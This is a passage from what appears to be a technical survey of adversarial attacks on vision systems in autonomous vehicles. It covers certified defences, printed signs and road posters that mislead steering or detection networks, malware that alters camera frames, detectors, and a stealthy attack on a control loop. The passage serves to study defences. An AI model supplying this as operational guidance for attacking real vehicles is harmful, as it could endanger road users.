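| 2 levels | 8 large | 53.9% (52.5–56.1) | 49.8% (46.2–51.8) |
| 8 levels | 9 small | 72.2% (71.3–73.7) | 66.9% (63.4–71.0) |
| 8 levels | 8 large | 71.2% (70.8–72.3) | 67.3% (64.0–71.2) |

At 8 levels, the networks certified a correct label for 28% to 29% of natural images on average and a wrong label for about 33% of attack images. Some of the wrong labels may not be due to the attack, since the measure also counts images that the network misclassified and certified before the attack.

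For 2 levels, the preprint's text and table contradict each other. According to the text, about 15% of the attack images received a certificate, with an attack error just under 85%. The table implies between 34% and 54%, depending on the network. The attack succeeds in both versions, but neither figure is a reliable measure of how often.

The choice of L matters, since the attack's errors were about 50% higher when Ghiasi and colleagues aimed only for a wrong label and ignored the bounds. Ordinary adversarial images therefore tend to get weak certificates or none, and an attacker who wants a strong certificate has to optimize for it.

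### A later test with smaller perturbations

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) reran the Shadow Attack on ImageNet as a baseline for their own attack, GhostCert, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. They used 100 correctly classified photographs for each model and noise level. Against an ensemble of three networks under randomized smoothing, the Shadow Attack's success rate levelled off at about 40%. Against DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a vision transformer, it reached 30% to 65%. Newer defences therefore weaken the attack without stopping it, although researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method.

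In two examples of the Shadow Attack, the original photographs had certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58. The perturbations had norms of 13.28 and 12.94, or 33 and 22 times those radii, yet the altered images received certified radii of 1.14 and 1.23 for wrong labels. In a 224-by-224 image, shifting every pixel value by 8 to 9 levels gives a norm of about 13.

An attack doesn't need to be that large. If the original and the altered image both have valid certificates for different labels, their certified balls cannot overlap, because an image in both would need two labels. This gives

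‖δ‖₂ ≥ R_original + R_altered.

For radii of 0.40 and 1.23, the minimum perturbation norm is 1.63. GhostCert got a wrong label certified at radius 1.23 for the first photograph with a perturbation of norm 4, less than a third of the Shadow Attack's. That radius is the largest that smoothing can certify with σ = 0.5 and the 1,000 noisy copies that Vo and colleagues used, so the classifier probably gave the wrong label to every copy.

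GhostCert finds the regions of the photograph that matter most to the network, uses a segmentation model to align them with the outlines of objects, and changes only the five most important, without a smoothness penalty. Under σ = 0.25, it succeeded against the ensemble on almost every image. Forcing a particular wrong label was harder but still worked on more than 80% of images. In a survey covering the smallest and largest perturbation sizes, nearly 50 people usually found its images more natural than the Shadow Attack's.

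In a small side experiment on 20 photographs, with a norm of up to 10 and any wrong label allowed, the attack succeeded 90% of the time whether it changed the chosen regions or a random half of the pixels. So a perturbation has to be larger than the certified radius to defeat the ensemble, but it doesn't have to be smooth. Smoothness is one way to make a large perturbation look harmless.

The success rates need some caution because Vo and colleagues, according to their appendix, count an untargeted attack as successful if the classifier fails to certify the original label, which may include images on which it abstains. In the targeted experiments, they count abstentions separately. In one setting, with a norm of 2 and σ = 0.5, GhostCert made a single smoothed network abstain on 84% of images. Although abstaining on a stop sign is not the same as misreading it, a driver-assistance system that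 abstains has still failed to recognize the sign.

All of these results are for everyday photographs in digital form. On a road, such a perturbation would have to still work after a camera captures it. Dabouei and colleagues argue that smoothness makes a physical attack easier, because printers and cameras reproduce gradual changes better than fine noise, and because people may mistake the result for a natural shadow. However, they didn't print or photograph any of their perturbations.

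### Is the certificate wrong?

Supporters of certification answer that these attacks don't make the certificate's guarantee false, and Ghiasi and colleagues accept this. For the black swan, the certificate guarantees only that slightly different versions of the altered photograph are all labelled "hook", which is true. It also correctly rules out that somebody made the image by adding a perturbation smaller than the certified radius to an image with another label.

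*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, 2025) describes a flaw in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which uses Lipschitz constants. If all the scores for an image were equal, the program certified the result as robust at any radius, although the slightest change could alter the label. An attacker with access to the weights could search for such images. Correcting the program would remove these false certificates. The Shadow Attack involves no such flaw, because the program and the theorem both work as intended.

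The attack doesn't invalidate certified accuracy either. Massena and colleagues define the robustness radius as the distance to the nearest image that gets any label other than the true one. This radius is zero if the classifier is already wrong, as it is for the altered swan. The attack doesn't change the results of a test on clean images.

That definition requires the true label, which a car on the road doesn't have. Anyone who defends the certificate this way therefore can't use it in traffic as a sign that the car has classified the scene correctly, which is its most tempting use there.

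Stability is some evidence of correctness on natural images, where about five in six of the labels that Zargarbashi and colleagues certified for a standard network were correct. But this correlation holds for unmanipulated images, and the Shadow Attack selects images for which it fails. Requiring a larger radius can make the problem worse. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, the attack images had radii of about 0.22 with very little spread, while natural images averaged 0.14. Accepting only labels with a radius above 0.2 would admit nearly all of the attack images and reject most of the natural ones.

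Another argument for certificates is that they force attackers to make larger changes, which people or software are more likely to notice. Cullen and colleagues call the size of the certified ball a reliable proxy for how detectable an attack is and how much effort it takes. This is reasonable for noisy perturbations, since more noise is easier to see, but it works poorly for smooth ones. The uniform shift of 10 levels has a norm eight times the maximum radius of 1.9, yet it looks like a change of exposure, so even people who notice it have no reason to suspect an attack.

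Cullen and colleagues also show that certificates can help an attacker. If an image has a certified radius R, no image within that distance has a different label, so their attack searches only beyond it. Once the attack finds an image with a wrong label, it calculates that image's certified radius. Every image within the new radius has the same wrong label, so the attack can move back towards the original image by almost that distance and still keep the wrong label. It found smaller perturbations than comparable attacks 74% more often, and reduced the median perturbation norm by more than 10%.

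One recommendation is to keep certificates and class probabilities strictly confidential. This would hinder an attacker who can only send images to the system and read its replies. But certificates are supposed to withstand attackers who have the network's weights, and secrecy does little against them because they can compute the certificates themselves.

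## What do generators add to an attack?

SmoothFool and the Shadow Attack adjust the pixels directly and use a blur or a penalty to keep the result smooth. An attacker can instead leave the drawing to a program. The attacker then chooses only some control values z, and a generator G turns them into an image change:

x′ = x + G(z), with z chosen to do the most harm.

A generator changes the variables that the attacker searches over. To attack a 224 by 224 colour image pixel by pixel, the attacker has to choose 150,528 numbers, while a generator of cloudy textures may have only four to set. An attacker can find four numbers by trial and error, even with no access to the model beyond sending it images and reading its outputs.

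The generator also restricts the attacker, because it can't produce most possible image changes. Under the same size limit, the best generated change can't do more harm than the best one chosen pixel by pixel. In return, the attacker may need fewer queries or less computing time per image, and the result can look more natural.

### From textures to whole pictures

Procedural generators follow a fixed formula and need no training. Perlin noise, the best known in this field, is also used by film-makers to create natural-looking textures. It lays a grid over the image and gives each grid corner a random direction. For each pixel, it measures how far the pixel lies from each of the four surrounding corners along that corner's direction, then blends the four results with a smooth curve. Adding several such patterns, each finer and fainter than the last, produces a cloud-like texture.

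*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) turned Perlin noise into an attack with four control values. Two set the width of the pattern in each direction, one sets the number of layers, and the last, φ, sets the frequency of a sine function that turns each noise value p into sin(2πφp). *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) replaced Perlin noise with two related formulas, Simplex and Worley noise, and reported higher success.

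The sine function can make a generated disturbance change abruptly rather than smoothly. Suppose p differs by 0.01 between neighbouring pixels. With φ = 1, a full cycle from light to dark and back takes 100 pixels, which looks like soft shading. With φ = 50, the sine advances half a cycle per pixel, the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent.

Other generators are neural networks that learn to produce harmful disturbances. Training them takes a long time, but a trained network can produce the disturbance for a new frame in a single run. Image generators produce a whole new picture, x′ = G(z), without starting from a photograph x.

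### Printed objects that work frame after frame

A car's camera records a roadside object in many frames, from changing distances and angles, so a printed attack has to work in most of them. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) trained a generator to design one advertising sign that misleads a steering network for as long as the sign is in view. The generator was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to make this difficult. The discriminator kept the new sign close to the original advertisement, and a second training goal raised the steering error over a whole 20-frame clip.

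Kong and colleagues first inserted the signs digitally into seven driving scenes and tested three steering networks. The root-mean-square steering error was between 6.5 and 12.2 degrees, depending on the scene and network, compared with at most 2.6 degrees for the unaltered signs. They then printed two signs, filmed them from a car passing at 20 mph on a straight road, and later computed the steering angles from the video. The errors grew as the car got closer. With the altered McDonald's sign, the error stayed below 2.5 degrees in the first nine frames but reached 19.17 degrees in the last. The paper's text presents 19.17 degrees as an average, but its table gives an average error of 4.8 degrees for this sign and 7.2 degrees for the other, an Apple advertisement.

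The steering network never controlled the car. In a separate test, a person drove at 5 mph and turned the wheel by hand to match the computed steering errors, and the car reached the kerb after 10 seconds. This shows that one printed object can shift the network's steering output in the same direction across many frames, but it is weak evidence about a complete driving system.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, put the printed object on the road surface. Their posters measure 2 by 4 metres and resemble the surrounding road. They cause a 3D detector, which locates objects around the car from camera images, to report a vehicle that isn't there. If the car brakes hard in response, it could cause an accident.

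Wang and colleagues trained a GAN on more than 2,000 drone photographs of road surfaces, both to imitate them and to trigger the detector. For each scene, they then searched for generator control values that made the poster more effective, staying close to the starting values so that the poster still looked like a road. They tested six detectors on nuScenes, a large set of driving scenes, with posters inserted digitally 7 to 10 metres from the car. The table gives the share of 2,000 attempts in which the detector reported a vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

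| Object on the road | Success, lowest to highest of six detectors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2–1.5% |
| Flat photograph of a real vehicle | 6.3–45.1% |
| Road-style poster | 37.3–62.6% |
| Poster optimized pixel by pixel | 82.6–92.7% |

The pixel-by-pixel poster is far stronger but looks nothing like a road. It is also a single design, which a detector can learn to ignore. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on the posters, the pixel-by-pixel poster's success rate fell below 2%, while the road-style posters still succeeded about 20% of the time. So both the variety and the appearance of the generator's output matter.

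These success rates depend on generous criteria. Any detection scoring above 0.1 counted, and requiring the ghost to be within half a metre lowers the rates for road-style posters to between 8% and 29%. On one detector, the flat photograph succeeded almost as often as the poster, at 45.1% compared with 49.1%. An attacker also needs access to the target detector, because posters made for one type of detector succeeded against another in as few as 2.4% of attempts.

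For the physical tests, Wang and colleagues trained a detector for their own camera and printed a poster on banner fabric. The poster succeeded in 49.4% of cases in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. They didn't test it in rain or at night, when they suspect it would perform poorly.

Driving software may treat an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise. This filter works well against random errors. If a detector reported a nonexistent object in 10% of frames at random, the chance of five in a row would be one in 100,000. But a poster is present in all five frames, and if it fools the detector in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

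If each frame has a valid certificate that covers the disturbance in it, the guarantees hold whether or not the frames are independent. But certified accuracy on separate photographs can't predict how often several frames in a row will lack a certificate.

### A generator running inside the vehicle

An attacker who can change the camera's images electronically doesn't need a printed object that works everywhere. *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2022) assumes malware sits between the camera and the object detector of a car or drone that follows a target. Optimizing a new disturbance from scratch took about a second per image, even with only 20 steps, while the paper's trained generator runs once per frame.

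The control values describe a false bounding box by its position, width and height. A component trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) chooses these four numbers to steer the vehicle off course. The generator uses them and the current frame to produce a disturbance meant to create the false box and erase the others. A switch then predicts how well the generator will do with the chosen box, and leaves the frame alone if the prediction is worse than the average for other boxes.

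Yoon and colleagues tested the system in four simulations. The table shows how many of 50 runs ended in a collision.

| Simulation | No attack | Attack on every frame | Attack with the switch | Frames attacked with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flying to a car | 0% | 76% | 52% | 55.3% |
| Drone among cars and trucks | 0% | 36% | 20% | 42.7% |
| Car following a car | 0% | 74% | 76% | 72.8% |
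| Car following a car in traffic | 6% | 2% | 10% | 49.6% |

In the third simulation, the attack with the switch caused as many collisions while altering about a quarter fewer frames. For the drones, altering fewer frames led to fewer collisions. In traffic, the attacker's main aim was to make the car lose track of the one ahead, and the difference between 6% and 10% is only two runs. A simpler version of the generator, without memory of earlier frames, caused collisions in 30% of the traffic runs.

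The switch is designed to attack more when the generator is doing well, but it often didn't. In the two drone simulations it did so only slightly, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.11 in the intended direction. In both car simulations it attacked more when the generator was doing badly. The 50 runs come from the end of training, in the same simulated setting, so they don't show how the attack would perform in unfamiliar traffic. In the one physical test, a small indoor drone following a bottle crashed after ten minutes of training.

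Even an imperfect switch points to a weakness in how researchers report certificates. Suppose a classifier has certificates for 80% of frames. An attacker who strikes at random will hit a certified frame four times out of five, but one who has the network's weights can compute the same certificates and wait for an uncertified frame.

### Pictures without an original

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and Shu, 2018) generates adversarial images from scratch instead of altering a photograph. The method trains a GAN to draw images of a requested class, then searches for control values that make the GAN produce an image the target classifier gets wrong. To attack a traffic-sign classifier, an attacker would search for a generated stop sign that the classifier labels "speed limit". In the notation of *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with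 Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), such an image is x′ = G(z, y) with f(x′) ≠ y, where G is the generator, z its control values, y the requested label and f the classifier.

When an image has no clean original, the class the attacker requested serves as its true label. That label is wrong if the generator draws a poor stop sign, so Song and colleagues had people check that the images belonged to the intended class.

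A certificate for a generated image can be true, but it only rules out that the image is a slightly altered version of one the classifier labels differently. A generated image isn't an altered version of another image, so the certificate is no evidence that the label is correct. Song and colleagues report that their images got past certified defences on handwritten digits, and past adversarially trained classifiers on house numbers and faces.

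Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models because these produce better images than GANs, as *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) explains. That paper defines the resulting images as staying among realistic, benign data, while Dai and colleagues call them out-of-distribution samples near the decision boundary. If Dai and colleagues are right about the boundary, the images should have small certified radii. An attacker could probably enlarge the radii by searching further into the wrong label's region, as the Shadow Attack does.

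*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) applies the idea to driving. Its method, MIRAGE, attacks a network that maps the road from six cameras. The goal is either to add road boundaries to the map or to remove them. MIRAGE redraws a real nuScenes scene with a diffusion model, using 6 of the model's 20 denoising steps, so each attacked image has an original, but any pixel may differ from it. The tests use 100 scenes for each goal and include a path planner that relies on the map.

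### Fog over aerial photographs

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, use Perlin noise to draw fog. Their study concerns remote sensing, where a classifier labels aerial photographs as beach, harbour, car park and so on, and it includes no driving images. On a road, fog also thickens with distance, which their model leaves out. They blend the photograph x with a fog layer F:

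x′ = 0.4x + 0.6F.

If the fog differs from the photograph by 0.2 everywhere on a 0-to-1 scale, every value changes by 0.12, or 31 levels out of 255. In a 224-by-224 image, the ℓ2 norm of this change is 46.6, about 25 times the radius of 1.9 that smoothing could reach in the earlier example.

The fog alone does little damage at this density, where most of the eight classifiers kept more than 90% of their ordinary accuracy. The attack then adjusts the fog in 20 steps, each of which moves every value of the fog mask up or down by one level and blurs the mask slightly. The adjusted fog changed the label of 96.8% of correctly classified images in one dataset and of nearly all in another.

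Perlin noise therefore supplies only the starting point. The attacker then sets 150,528 mask values individually, as in a pixel-by-pixel attack, and the blur is about a third as wide as SmoothFool's light blur on ImageNet. The mask makes up 80% of the fog layer, so the adjustments move no image value by more than 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6 levels compared with the same fog without them. These small adjustments do most of the harm, and they are hidden by the much larger change from the fog itself, which the classifiers mostly tolerate.

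The filtering tests suggest that the adjusted fog is smoother than ordinary adversarial noise, but that some of its harmful change is still fine detail. On one network, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from about 97% to 30%. On another network, a filter that reduces total variation was less effective. The fog still succeeded on 68% of images, compared with 23% to 24% for two ordinary attacks.

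Zhuang and colleagues also generated fog to attack three networks and tested it on five others. It succeeded 51.6% of the time on the first dataset, against 50.6% for the best competing attack, and 83.7% on the second, against 76.3%. Since they set no limit on the perturbation's norm, part of the lead may come from the fog itself.

### Which assumptions fail

| Disturbance | Small norm | One region | Independent frames | Clean original |
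|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside sign | No fixed limit | Yes | No, the same sign in every frame | Yes |
| Generator inside the vehicle | Limited by a scale factor | No | No, the switch picks the frames | Yes |
| Road-style poster | No | Yes | No, the same poster in every frame | Yes |
| Generated picture | No | No | Tested on separate images | None, or only a loose one |
| Fog on aerial photographs | No | No | Tested on separate images | Yes |

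The sign and the poster each stay within one region, but the patch certificates described earlier do not cover their effects. Those certificates protect labels and the detection of real objects, whereas the sign changes a steering angle and the poster causes the detector to report an object that does not exist. ObjectSeeker keeps every box the detector finds in the original image, so a ghost vehicle would remain in its output.

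A generated disturbance can still fall inside a norm-based certificate. Yoon and colleagues multiply the generator's output by 0.05 before adding it to the frame. If that output lies between −1 and 1, the disturbance changes no pixel value by more than 13 levels. With a factor of 2/255, the limit would be 2 levels, and an ℓ∞ certificate for 2 levels would cover everything the generator could produce, however it was trained and whatever its control values. A certificate for 10 levels around a foggy photograph would cover the adjustments that Zhuang and colleagues make, though not the fog. Such certificates are hard to obtain, as the earlier results for 8 levels showed.

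A limit on the control values is harder to use. MIRAGE allows changes of up to 0.5 in the diffusion model's latent space, which doesn't translate directly into a number of pixel levels. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, the picture changes by at most L times the change in the control values. But for a large generator, the provable L is likely to be far too big to be useful, for the same reason as in an ordinary classifier. Certificates in latent space avoid the conversion. They treat the generator and the classifier as one function and prove that its output is stable over a range of control values.

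## Can detectors catch smooth or generated disturbances?

A disturbance that no certificate covers may still leave traces, and a detector raises an alarm when it finds them. Most detectors have no proven guarantees, and researchers designed many of them for fine, noisy perturbations.

### The traces

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in 2017, compares a classifier's scores for an image before and after a filter blurs it or reduces its number of brightness levels. An untouched stop sign gets nearly the same scores both times. If fine noise has made the classifier read the stop sign as a speed limit sign, the filter removes much of the noise, the scores change sharply and the detector flags the image.

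Smooth perturbations pass through such filters. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels reduces a checkerboard of +10 and −10 levels to zero but leaves a uniform darkening of 10 levels unchanged. If the darkening caused the wrong label, the classifier will probably return the same wrong label after filtering, so a detector that compares the two labels will find no disagreement.

ContraNet, a different kind of detector, redraws the image, taking the predicted class into account. If the classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the redrawn image should look like a speed limit sign and differ from the photograph. This mismatch doesn't depend on how fine the perturbation is, so the approach could in principle catch haze as well as noise. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) uses ContraNet as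 a baseline on CIFAR-10, where it caught 75% to 88% of ordinary attacks and flagged 9% of clean images. ContraNet doesn't scale to ImageNet.

Statistical detectors use the network's internal activations. One computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of clean images, relative to the usual spread of the clean activations. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) notes that such methods often perform worse on deeper networks and more complex images.

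A vehicle can also check its camera against its own motion. A Kalman filter predicts the vehicle's next position from its current position and controls, then compares the prediction with the measurement. If the difference is large relative to the expected noise, the detector raises an alarm. This can expose a disturbance that makes the vehicle's estimated position jump between frames. A printed poster is harder to detect this way because it is a real object and moves through the picture like any other.

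### Cleaning the image

Purification removes the disturbance without flagging the input. Defense-GAN, for example, searches a generator's latent space for the image closest to the input and classifies that image instead. Diffusion models can also purify an image by adding noise and then removing it, which tends to remove fine adversarial patterns too.

Purification assumes that a clean image looks more natural than an attacked one. But a slightly dark or hazy stop sign also looks natural, so a generator trained on ordinary photographs can probably reproduce it with the haze intact. Consistent with this, Vo and colleagues found that the Shadow Attack often still worked against DensePure's diffusion denoiser.

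### Low frequencies against filters

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested directly whether smooth attacks get past filters. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of waves using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, and set only the waves with the lowest frequencies. If the attacker uses the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, a perturbation to a 224-by-224 colour image has 2,352 numbers to choose instead of 150,528.

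That is enough freedom. The table shows the results of an attack with full access to an undefended ImageNet network. The norms are calculated from the published average squared errors.

| Numbers the attacker can set | Success | Approximate ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all frequencies) | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

Guo and colleagues then tested an attacker who can only send images to the classifier and read the labels. The attack starts from a heavily altered image with a wrong label and moves it towards the original by trial and error. They put one of two filters in front of the classifier, either JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits (eight levels) per colour value. The unrestricted attack made no progress against either filter in 30,000 queries. When the attack used only low frequencies, the average squared error between the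 altered image and the original fell to about 0.001, the level they count as a success. The attacker didn't need to know which filter the defender had chosen.

An error of 0.001 corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of 12.3, or a shift of about 8 levels in every colour value, so these perturbations are not tiny. The experiment used the filters to clean the image but did not compare the outputs before and after filtering, as feature squeezing does. The same perturbations would probably escape feature squeezing, since they still work after the filter, but this is an inference.

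Without any filter, restricting the attack to low frequencies reduced the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) saw a similar gain with Perlin noise, the procedural texture behind the fog attack on aerial photographs. Their attack had to produce a particular wrong label on an undefended ImageNet classifier within 15,000 queries. Drawing the trial perturbations from Perlin noise raised its success rate from 33% to 57%. They chose smooth patterns because most of the winning defences in a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, were designed to filter out high-frequency noise.

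Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked the four best defences from that competition. One used a trained denoiser, a form of purification. Another resized and padded the image at random, a third applied random shears, shifts, zooms and rotations, and the fourth applied a median filter. Each defence processed the image before passing it to the same adversarially trained network. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16 levels, or 32 when they aimed for a particular wrong label.

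Sharma and colleagues tested whether smoothness itself mattered by also limiting the attack to high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of waves each time. Low-frequency attacks always worked best. Against them, the four filters gave the network almost no extra protection, and the winning denoiser gave none. The defended models were roughly as vulnerable as an ordinary undefended network.

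Low frequencies gave no advantage against undefended networks in these tests. This doesn't contradict the results of Guo and Brunner, because Sharma and colleagues computed their perturbations from a network's gradients instead of guessing. Smooth perturbations reduce the number of queries an attacker needs when guessing, but their main benefit to an attacker with gradients is getting past defences built for noise.

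The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network, the attack succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all frequencies, 46.4% when it could use a quarter of them, and 26.5% when it could use only the lowest 16 per colour channel. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so they have few frequencies to choose from. Filters may therefore fail more badly on a full camera frame than on the small crop of a distant sign.

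A defender can't just filter out the low frequencies instead because, as Guo and colleagues note, they contain most of the information that defines an image's content, including the shape of the sign.

### A detector trained on several attacks

AEGIS combines several of these approaches. Its first stage is a GAN discriminator, which Boughdiri and colleagues train to classify images as clean or as one of five types of attack. The second stage makes ten altered copies of the image by flipping, warping, blurring, compressing or partly covering it, or by changing its brightness. It then measures how often the label changes and how much the network's internal activations vary across the copies. The last stage turns these measurements into a verdict and an estimate of how uncertain that verdict is.

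The test used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The measure reported below is the AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen attacked image than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Type of attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pixel noise, one step (FGSM) | 96.1% |
| Pixel noise, many steps (PGD) | 94.2% |
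| Patch | 91.0% |
| "Functional", such as altered texture or material | 89.4% |
| Geometric, such as rotation or warping | 88.3% |

None of the five categories is a low-frequency or generator-based attack. The functional and geometric attacks are the closest to these, and the detector does worst on them. The discriminator was trained on both types, so a new type of disturbance would probably be even harder to detect.

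The stage that measures instability has a more basic problem with smooth attacks, because it relies on wrong labels being fragile. The Shadow Attack searches for wrong labels that stay the same across hundreds of noisy copies of an image, and such a label may well survive ten flips and blurs too. This is an inference from how the attack works, since AEGIS was not tested against it. Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks and physical conditions among the remaining risks.

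The description of the training also leaves open how the final classifier learned to name the type of attack. According to the paper, it was trained only on clean images, which can't by themselves teach it to do that.

### Flagging small margins

Zhang and colleagues present a detector that provably raises an alarm for every perturbation that changes the label and has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. It may also raise alarms on clean images.

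The proof uses the classifier's margin q on each image. Suppose a perturbation δ turns "stop" into "speed limit". On the clean image x, "stop" leads "speed limit" by at least q(x). On the attacked image x̂, "speed limit" leads "stop" by at least q(x̂). The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least q(x) + q(x̂). If the network has Lipschitz constant L, this difference can change by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, so

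q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ − q(x).

A successful attack within the budget must therefore land close to the decision boundary. Although q(x) is unknown, it can't be negative, so flagging every image with a margin below √2 · L · ε catches all such attacks. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71.

This rule is equivalent to flagging every image whose certified radius, margin / (√2 · L), is below ε. Yet at ε = 0.5 the paper reports a false-alarm rate of 58.5% for its own rule and 86% for a baseline that flags small certified radii on the same Lipschitz network. The difference may arise because the baseline computes its radii with a looser formula.

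Ordinary networks have no useful known L. Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image z:

1. Run a short attack on z that tries to change its label and moves the image by at most ε. Call the result z′.
2. Compute q(z′), the lead that z's original label still has at z′. It is negative if another label has taken over.
3. Estimate L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε).
4. Flag the image if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

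Substituting the third line into the fourth gives q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which holds exactly when q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore flags an image when the detector's own small attack changes the label or brings it to a tie. This test can catch an attacked image because the clean original, which has a different label, is within a distance of ε. A clean image triggers a false alarm whenever the small attack would work on it.

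A second version also moves the image towards a larger margin and uses the resulting point in the estimate. The table gives the range over both versions, except for SortNet, a Lipschitz network with a known L. "Certified" is the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged and for which the proof's condition held.

| Network and images | ε | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged | Certified |
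|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% | 100% |
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 15–16% | 62–63% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 30% | 75–76% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93–94% | 79–83% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.5–99.7% | 9% | 20–64% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 54–55% | 42–76% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.1 | 97–100% | 3–4% | 35–63% |

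For VGG16, an ordinary network, the paper's abstract gives the certified share as 62% to 82%, while its table goes up to 83%. The condition for certification holds if L′ is at least as large as the constant required by the clean and attacked images. Checking this requires the clean image, so a car can't tell whether an alarm, or the absence of one, is certified.

The certified share also depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack that stays within the budget and maximizes the wrong label's margin. On CIFAR-10, both versions still flagged every successful attack, but the certified share fell to between 3% and 30.5%. A more compute-intensive estimate of L′ raised it to between 67.5% and 99.5%. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of attempts changed the label undetected. These results are strong evidence that the detector works within its budget, with or without the certificate.

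Processing time is a problem for driving. Zhang and colleagues put the time available for a vehicle's perception at tens of milliseconds, but the faster version takes 190 milliseconds to process an ImageNet picture on a data-centre graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.6 metres in that time.

### Beyond the budget

Zhang and colleagues make no claim about perturbations larger than ε. They argue that ℓ2 budgets cover many practical threats, such as stickers on signs and changes in the frequency domain, but this depends on the size of the budget. The largest ε they report for ImageNet is 1.0, while the haze in the earlier example has a norm of 17.6 and the small black sticker has a norm of 15.6.

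The detector's rule suggests that it would pass an image with a large smooth perturbation as clean if the wrong label is stable over a distance greater than ε, because the detector's own attack couldn't change that label. The Shadow Attack searches for such images. On CIFAR-10, its wrong labels had average certified radii above 0.2, so a typical image would pass at a budget of 0.1. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't test the detector against such an attack.

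The detector should do better against SmoothFool, which stops near the boundary. The short attack would probably push the image back across the boundary, even if the smooth perturbation was larger than ε. The proof doesn't cover this case, and an attacker who knows about the detector can keep perturbing the image until the margin is large.

Raising ε to cover the haze would make the detector useless. At ε = 1, it already rejects 95% of clean images on SortNet.

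### Images that fit the vehicle's motion

A detector that checks the camera against the vehicle's motion doesn't depend on pixel norms, but it can still miss attacks. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) prove in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* that, under certain conditions, an attacker can push a machine far outside its safe range while no anomaly detector does much better than guessing.

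An attack's stealth can be measured by comparing the chance of an alarm under attack with the chance of an alarm in normal operation. For a detector that guesses at random, the two are equal. An attack is stealthy to within 0.1, for example, if no detector can be more than 0.1 likelier to raise an alarm under attack than in normal operation. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would then detect the attack at most 11% of the time.

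Theorem 1 of the paper gives a sufficient condition: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most log(1/(1 − g²)), where g is the allowed gap between the rates. For a gap of 0.1, the limit is about 0.01. This limit applies to the whole sequence of measurements since the attack began, so it doesn't reset with each frame.

The attack works by showing the controller a false position that behaves exactly like a real one. Suppose x is a vehicle's deviation from its path, u the controller's correction and w random noise. Without correction, the deviation grows by 10% per step:

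x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The controller subtracts 0.6 times the deviation it measures, so in normal operation x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), and the vehicle stays near its path. The attacker now replaces the measurement with e = x − s, where the offset s starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% per step. The controller corrects for e, and the equations give

e(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.6e(t) + w(t) − 1.1s(t) = 0.5e(t) + w(t).

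This is the law of normal operation, so the false measurements look normal. The true deviation is e + s, and s grows from 0.001 to 13.8 over 100 steps. The only trace is the initial jump of 0.001, which halves with every step and disappears in the noise.

With a camera, the attacker has to supply the image it would record from the false position. For a lane-keeping car, this means shifting the image of the lane left or right. The shifted image needs no adversarial pattern, and its pixel changes can be any size.

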